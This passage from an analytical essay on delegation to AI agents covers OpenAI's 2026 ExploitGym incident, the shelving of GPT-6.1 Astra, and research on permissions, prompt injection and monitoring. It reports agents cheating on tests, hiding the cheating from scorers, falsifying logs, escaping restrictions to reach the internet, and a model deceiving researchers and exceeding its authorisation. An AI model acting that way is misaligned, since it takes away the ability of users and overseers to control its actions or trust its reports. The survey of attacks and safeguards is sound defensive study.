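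The July agents do not fully fit this pattern, because they misbehaved during a test. They tried to hide their cheating from the scorer, but both METR and OpenAI found little sign that they tried to deceive people. They also made no serious effort to hide their written reasoning, which is one reason the investigators could learn so much.

METR found that agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, all of them small and apparently experimental. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its scorers and monitors use. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless those logs differ from the transcripts that METR received. Either way, a success ratio is useful only if the trustee cannot edit the data used to calculate it.

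An agent's record can also mislead when the agent isn't pretending, because the tasks change. An agent with a clean record on solvable tasks might behave very differently when it cannot succeed. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

Such tasks also occur in ordinary work. A payment agent that receives an invoice from a seller whose bank account has closed should report that it cannot pay. A very persistent agent might instead search the company's files for another account or use a colleague's login to change the seller's details. Thousands of successful payments to open accounts would give the purchasing agent little idea of which response to expect.

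### OpenAI's decisions from July to December

OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests on 20 July and five days later stopped all training and use of the research model. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI addestra l'AI senza Internet dopo le evasioni degli agenti*, the company also paused training for two weeks after the incident. It paused again in late September because another agent had got around its restrictions and reached the internet.

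Training resumed on 1 October without an internet connection. The agents now use an offline imitation with a search index, copies of web pages and a message board. This protects outsiders, but it may also make the agents' training record less representative of their later work, because an agent that has behaved well in the imitation has not yet shown how it behaves with real websites and other people's accounts.

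In late September, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model had acted beyond its assigned tasks and tried to deceive researchers. The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws as FTC opens probe* quotes a milder description from Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said that the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on how it told users about the work it had done.

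People had expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be especially good at working without human help, and the two faults Jain named are particularly serious for that use. A user who does not watch the agent work depends on it to stay within its permissions, and often learns what it did only from its own report. If that report is also unreliable, the user may not find out that anything went wrong.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the model does better on complex professional work and produces documents that follow the user's directions more closely. An agent can produce a spreadsheet that follows directions perfectly even if it opened files it had no permission to use, so these improvements are weak evidence that OpenAI has solved the previous model's problem.

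A week later, Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) summarised Axios interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. Employees said that some unreleased models were more capable but harder to control, and that the companies might never release some of them. Neither company had announced a general halt to releases.

By 1 December, OpenAI's leaders were proposing shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that companies would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before their models crossed a set level of capability. For the first such level, OpenAI wants the criteria to focus on whether people can still monitor the models, because it has found that monitoring gets harder as models become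 more capable. If that is right, supervision becomes less effective as the possible damage from unsupervised models increases. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

### From tests to ordinary use

The July incident cannot be used to estimate how often agents exceed their permissions in everyday work. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, many with impossible tasks and some with far more time to reason than its customers' agents get. Most of those that joined the attack ran on a model trained to be unusually persistent. The 700 participants were also not independent cases, because they had found a way to influence one another.

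OpenAI reports that the missing safeguards make a large difference. It repeated the test with the instructions and software that customers get with Codex, its coding agent. In these preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to break into systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its previous level. OpenAI also found that Codex's software for reviewing risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. These results are somewhat reassuring for customers, but OpenAI was assessing its own product after an embarrassing incident, and it already knew which behaviour to look for.

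A hundredfold reduction may also leave many cases. Suppose agents exceeded their permissions in one of every 100 very difficult tasks without safeguards, and in one of every 10,000 with them. If customers delegated a million such tasks a day, agents with safeguards would still exceed their permissions about 100 times a day. The real rates could be far lower or higher, and a test built around impossible hacking tasks is a poor way to estimate them.

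The incident is better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens. Agents knowingly went beyond explicit instructions, and some of them ran on a model that the public can use. OpenAI, which had built the models and had monitoring software in place, took more than a week to find out. Estimating how often agents do this in ordinary use would require observing a sample of ordinary work, preferably without the agents knowing which tasks are in the sample.

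## Delegation with limited permissions and checked results

A trustor that stops watching an agent can still limit the agent's actions and check its results. These limits and checks reduce the damage if the trustor has misjudged the agent. OpenAI relied on such a limit in July 2026, when it ran its agents in an environment it wrongly believed was sealed. Some newer designs give each agent its own narrow permissions, which stay in place however much the agents trust one another.

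### The trust-vulnerability paradox

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that trust between agents helps them complete tasks but also leads them to reveal more information and allow more access than the task requires. They call this the "trust-vulnerability paradox".

Xu and colleagues tested it with pairs of language-model agents. One agent held sensitive information and the other asked it for help. For example, an agent planning a budget needs a team's total cost, and the agent with the payroll data can reply with the total or with every employee's name and salary. The study covered 19 scenarios and 1,488 conversations. Instructions such as "you trust Jay very much" set the trust of the agent holding the information at one of three levels, numbered 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9.

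The over-exposure rate is the share of conversations in which the agent's final answer contained more than the task required. The table shows the rates with AgentScope, one of three software frameworks that connected the agents.

| Model | Low trust (0.1) | Medium trust (0.5) | High trust (0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 22% | 71% |

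How often agents revealed too much also depended on the framework. At low trust, DeepSeek did so in 12% of conversations with AgentScope, 26% with LangGraph and 38% with AutoGen. Average exposure rose with trust in all three, but results varied by scenario, and in one AutoGen scenario exposure fell from 80% to 40%. Urgent or unexpected requests led to more exposure (41%) than impersonation attempts (20%), perhaps because the agents could recognise an obvious trick.

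The evidence that trust also raised task success is weak. Xu and colleagues report success rates for Llama of 5%, 22% and 71%, identical to its exposure rates, so they do not seem to have measured success separately. Success and exposure are also hard to distinguish in some scenarios. In one, a manager must keep the code to a gold warehouse secret, but the warehouse is on fire and she cannot move the gold alone. Giving the code to a trusted employee may well be the right decision, but the study's strictest standard counts it as exposure.

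The study did not measure excessive use of access either. Its figure for "authorization drift" is the variance of the exposure rate across the three trust levels. In one scenario, DeepSeek revealed sensitive information every time at every level, so its drift was zero. The agents had no tools, so they could not have used any access they gained. According to the paper, the trust level also changed how strictly the agent refused requests and how much detail it gave, so part of the increase in exposure may come from the design of the experiment.

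Xu and colleagues tried two defences on DeepSeek and Llama. Splitting the sensitive information among several agents lowered exposure at high trust from 50% to 39% for DeepSeek and from 71% to 38% for Llama. A guardian agent that checked messages before they went out lowered it to 40% for DeepSeek and 36% for Llama. With either defence, more than a third of high-trust conversations still revealed too much. At low trust, splitting the information made exposure more common, which they attribute to the additional messages it required.

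In this experiment, trust meant a greater willingness to share, but a trustor that reduces supervision does not have to share more. The purchasing agent can stop watching the payment agent without sending it the company's payroll records, as long as what the payment agent can see depends on its task and not on how much the purchasing agent trusts it.

### From splitting a task to assigning responsibility

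*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes a procedure for delegation among agents and people. Suppose a company asks an agent to furnish a new office.

The agent first splits the job into parts. It may delegate a part only if somebody can verify the result precisely. Otherwise, it has to split that part further. Tomašev and colleagues call this rule "contract-first decomposition". For example, "Find good chairs" is too vague to verify, but anyone can check whether a supplier has offered 40 chairs of a given size for less than 8,000, with delivery by 1 March.

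Other agents, or people, then bid for each part. The delegating agent compares their price, speed, privacy and reliability, and checks digital certificates of their skills. It also considers their reputation and applies a private trust threshold that can be higher for riskier jobs. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that an agent could improve its reputation by accepting only easy jobs. The resulting contract sets penalties for failure and compensation if the delegator cancels.

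The successful bidder receives only the permissions it needs. These can be standing permissions for routine work that is easy to undo, but for high-stakes work they last only as long as the task and may require a person's approval. If an agent delegates part of its job, it can pass on only part of its permissions. For example, an agent with access to one project folder could let another agent read a single file there, but could not give it access to the company's email. If an agent's reputation suddenly drops, the system cancels its permissions all along the chain.

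The contract also determines how closely the delegator monitors the work. The delegator might check only the result, ask for regular progress reports, or follow each step. If the delegate falls behind, the delegator can give the job to another delegate. This can happen automatically when the failure is reversible, but when it is irreversible and the stakes are high, the system stops the work or calls a person.

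The delegator has to verify the result before releasing payment. It can inspect the work itself, hire an auditor, or ask several agents to judge the work and reward those that agree with the majority. For some computations, the delegate can supply a cryptographic proof that it ran the agreed program correctly, though this doesn't show that the program was the right one to run. The delegator can also challenge a result within a set period, and the delegate loses a deposit if the challenge succeeds.

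Each party is responsible to whoever hired it. If the chair supplier hires a haulier that loses the chairs, the company claims from the supplier and the supplier claims from the haulier. In long chains, Tomašev and colleagues want "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a person for new authority. If an agent accepts liability, claims against it can be paid only from its deposit or its operator's money.

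Tomašev and colleagues report no experiments. *AESP* (2026), a later proposal for payments by agents, describes their framework as conceptual and notes that they leave its implementation open. Existing standards lack some of what the framework needs. For example, A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents, accepts a task as complete once the delegate marks it complete. Other researchers have tested ways to narrow permissions and to validate what agents return, but those tests do not cover the framework's bidding, penalties or liability rules.

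### Permissions for an agent under an attacker's control

An invoice can contain hidden instructions for a payment agent to send the money elsewhere. This attack is called prompt injection, and it sometimes works on language models. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, therefore assume that an attacker fully controls everything the model writes. They call a system well governed only if such an agent can't exceed its permissions or use a stolen credential from another program, and if it leaves a record of what it did.

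They consider four threats. An attacker may trick an agent into misusing access it legitimately holds, which security researchers call the confused deputy problem. The attacker may also steal a credential and use it elsewhere, lead an agent to obtain permissions beyond its task, or take over a sub-agent whose permissions are too broad.

They derived eight requirements from these threats. They then examined the default settings of LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, which developers use to build systems of agents, and of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the requirements. The table shows the results for MCP.

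| Requirement | MCP |
|---|---|
| Every permission traces back to a person | Partly |
| Each delegation can only narrow permissions | No |
| A stolen credential does not work for another program | Partly |
| Credentials expire quickly | Yes |
| Keys change automatically | Partly |
| Cancelling a permission takes effect promptly | Partly |
| A tamper-evident log connects every action with a chain of delegation | No |
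| Software outside the model decides what the agent may do | Partly |

The last requirement matters most, because a hijacked model that controls access can simply grant it.

Dantuluri and Sundi ran only LangGraph, with a script in place of the language model. They assessed CrewAI and AutoGen by inspecting their code, and MCP by reading its specification. Their ratings are also inconsistent, since elsewhere in the paper they give MCP no credit for changing keys or cancelling permissions but partial credit for its log. They acknowledge that none of these frameworks claims to be an authorisation system. Developers can add the missing controls, though many may not. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey of 7,973 MCP servers in use, which found that over 40% offered tools without checking who was asking.

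Both authors have a commercial interest in this finding because they work for VotalAI, which sells LLM Shield, a product meant to supply the missing controls. The finding does have some independent support, as a separate audit they cite found a similar gap in LangGraph and two other toolkits.

They also built a broker, a small program that sits between agents and tools. Suppose the purchasing agent may pay any supplier up to 5,000. It requests a permission from the broker for the payment agent to pay one seller 400 within the next ten minutes. The broker signs this permission and ties it to the payment agent's identity. Before each payment, the broker checks the signature, the identity, the limits and whether anyone has cancelled the permission. If a hijacked payment agent requests a larger payment, the broker will reject it.

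In Dantuluri and Sundi's tests, all four attacks succeeded against a system without the broker and failed against one with it. The broker also withstood 11 attacks on its own design and rejected 200,000 forged permissions. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a hijacked sub-agent could perform an average of 1.5 of 8,100 possible actions, compared with all 8,100 when it had the main agent's full access. These figures only count the actions the sub-agent had permission to perform, so they provide little evidence about attacks in practice.

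Dantuluri and Sundi did not use a live language model or test LLM Shield itself in these experiments, and they have not yet added the broker to any of the frameworks. A thief who steals the payment agent's permissions can use them if the thief can also imitate the agent's identity.

A hijacked agent can also do harm within its permissions. The payment agent could pay the 400 for an order that the company has cancelled, or write the company's bank balance in the payment's reference line, where the seller can read it. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that permissions alone can't prevent such a leak. If an agent may use a channel that outsiders can observe, a monitor that ignores both the content and the quantity of what passes through can't stop information from escaping, so a person or another program has to read the reference line.

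Checking whether an action fits the user's purpose is harder than checking a permission. *SentinelAgent* (2026) combines checks of an agent's intent before it acts, its permissions as it acts and its output afterwards. Together, the checks detected every attack in 516 scenarios, with no false alarms. The intent check was the weak part, as its language model recognised only 1.7% of malicious delegations before training on 190 examples and 88.3% afterwards. Even if all 516 scenarios had been attacks, detecting every one would be compatible with a true miss rate of about one in 170, and real attackers would look for the attacks that get through.

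### Turning trust scores into permissions

How trustworthy an agent seems has no effect on Dantuluri and Sundi's broker. In *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026) instead let an agent's trust scores determine its permissions. Each agent has five scores, for the reliability of its claims, its behaviour, its adherence to its role, its social accountability and its compliance with institutional rules.

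The scores resemble the beta reputation estimates, with older results counting for less, but in Nipu and colleagues' simulation each failure counts three times as much as a success. If an agent passes a share ρ of its checks, its score settles at

ρ ÷ [ρ + 3(1 − ρ)].

An agent that passes 90% of its checks scores 0.75, and one that passes 30% scores 0.125. A low score can also reduce the scores that depend on it. For example, an agent might score 0.9 for agreeable behaviour but 0.3 for reliable claims. If good behaviour depends fully on reliable claims, its behaviour score falls to 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.27.

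The system then combines the scores. Ignoring the dependencies, suppose a payment agent scores 0.9 for behaviour, 0.9 for adherence to its role and 0.3 for reliability. The average is 0.7, while the weakest-link rule gives the lowest score, 0.3. If access to the bank account requires 0.6, the agent gets access under averaging but not under the weakest-link rule. The weakest-link rule seems right here, because good behaviour does not make up for misreading account numbers.

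Nipu and colleagues use a formula that can be set anywhere between the two rules. With equal weights and the exponent from their simulation, it gives

[(0.9⁻⁶ + 0.9⁻⁶ + 0.3⁻⁶) ÷ 3]^(−1/6) = 0.36,

which is close to the weakest link. The system gives more weight to whichever kind of failure has recently caused the most harm. It grants a permission only if the combined score and any scores that matter particularly for that permission are high enough, and it recalculates them at every step.

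Strict rules like this sometimes take permission away from good agents. If each of five scores had an independent 2% chance of being too low by mistake, a good agent would lose its permission almost 10% of the time under the weakest-link rule.

Nipu and colleagues tested the system in a numerical simulation of a single agent, with random numbers in place of a language model. For 80 steps, the agent passed about 90% of all its checks. Its reliability then dropped to 30%, while its behaviour stayed good. Across 400 runs, the system withdrew a high-risk permission an average of 3.1 steps after the drop. A rule that considered only behaviour would have left the permission in place.

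This speed is less impressive than it looks, because the agent's combined score must already have been close to the threshold of 0.55 before the change. With the published settings, its reliability score would have been about 0.75 before the change and still about 0.68 three steps later, so the combined score can't have fallen far in that time. An honest agent that passed 90% of its checks would have had the same narrow margin, and Nipu and colleagues do not report how often such agents lose their permissions.

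They claim to have broken the trust-vulnerability paradox, since an agent can no longer gain access merely by behaving agreeably. Their proof assumes that a compromised agent starts to fail checks that somebody has thought to run. The exploiter in Han and colleagues' game would pass every check until it had the permission it wanted. If it then needed only one harmful payment, its scores would fall only after it had made the payment.

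### Reliability along a chain

Suppose the furnishing job passes through four delegates that each succeed 95% of the time, and the job fails if any of them fails. If their failures are independent, all four succeed with probability 0.95⁴, or about 81%.

Checking results between delegates can make up for much of this loss. If each check leads to the repair of nine faults in ten, each stage succeeds 99.5% of the time and the chain of four about 98%. A single check at the end would take less work, but by then three delegates might have worked with a faulty result from the first.

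If the delegates' failures are not independent, the trustor can be either better or worse off. If all four delegates failed on exactly the same jobs, the chain would succeed 95% of the time. But such delegates, like copies of one model, would probably also overlook one another's mistakes.

The first trustor usually can't check every stage itself. The supplier may not want to reveal which haulier it uses, and the company has no contract with the haulier. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that each delegate monitor the next one and send a signed report back up the chain. The signature proves who wrote the report but not that it is true, so the company has to trust the supplier's ability to supervise as well as its ability to supply chairs. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that an independent body certify how each delegate monitors others.

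Instructions can also change as agents pass them down a chain. Tomašev and colleagues worry that agents will carry out any request that does not clearly break a rule, so that small misunderstandings pass from one agent to the next. They want agents to question ambiguous requests or ask a person. Each question takes time, and the delays add up in a long chain.

### What permissions and checks cost

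A good record is evidence that an agent will probably succeed, and limited permissions reduce the loss if it fails. In the earlier payment example, a spending limit that cut the possible loss from 9,990 to 90 would lower the maximum value of supervision from 180 to 1.8. The purchasing agent could then do without supervision that costs 2, even though the payment agent would be no more reliable.

A lower spending limit can also turn an expected loss into an expected gain. Without supervision, the purchasing agent loses 190 per payment on average if a failure costs 9,990, but gains 8 if a failure costs 90. A low limit works only for tasks that don't require a large payment, so it can't make it safe to let an unreliable agent buy a building.

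Enforcing a permission takes very little computing time. Dantuluri and Sundi measured 2.6 millionths of a second per decision. They put a full content check by VotalAI's own safety model at about 190 thousandths of a second, roughly 70,000 times as long.

People's time probably costs more than either. Suppose somebody spends five minutes working out which permissions a payment agent needs, and then saves three seconds per payment by supervising it less. That person recovers those five minutes after 100 payments, but for a single payment, working out the permissions would take far longer than paying the invoice by hand. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest skipping the procedure for short, predictable, low-stakes tasks.

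Permissions can also be too narrow. An agent that lacks access to a file it needs has to stop and ask, which brings back the problem of inattentive approval. Tomašev and colleagues recommend saving such interruptions for uncertain or critical decisions. If people grant broad permissions in advance to avoid these requests, they lose most of the protection.

How hard it is to check a result depends on the task. Tests can check some programs in seconds. Tomašev and colleagues give open-ended research as an example of a task that is hard to verify, and designing a compelling logo as one where success is a matter of taste. Some flaws only show up much later, such as a contract clause that fails in court or a hidden backdoor in a program. For work that is hard to verify, they call for "high-trust delegatees or expensive, labor-intensive oversight", so their procedure still relies on trust or supervision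 for such work.

Splitting the task further does not always help. Somebody can check every fact in a market study and find them all correct, even though the study omits the most important one. Splitting can also hide a job's purpose. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a criminal could divide an illegal project into parts that each look harmless, so that no delegate would see enough to refuse.

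### The EU's oversight duty

Competition may lead agents' operators to skip expensive checks, so Tomašev and colleagues want some checks to be compulsory, for example on financial transactions. In a related approach, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design systems classified as high-risk so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

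The duty depends on the system's classification, so a good track record does not remove it. But the article requires only that people can oversee the system effectively, not that somebody watches every action. Narrow permissions and result checks could therefore form part of the oversight, though they would not replace human overseers.

The duty does not yet apply. An amending law, summarised by the law firm Cooley, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI in certain regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028. The listed fields would probably include an agent that ranks job applicants but not one that pays for office supplies.

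It will be hard to tell whether a company complies with human oversight requirements. The people overseeing a system need to understand its limitations and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes it as an open challenge to define how much understanding and awareness is enough, and when oversight counts as effective. The testers who let most of a coding agent's dangerous commands through showed that the power to intervene is not enough.
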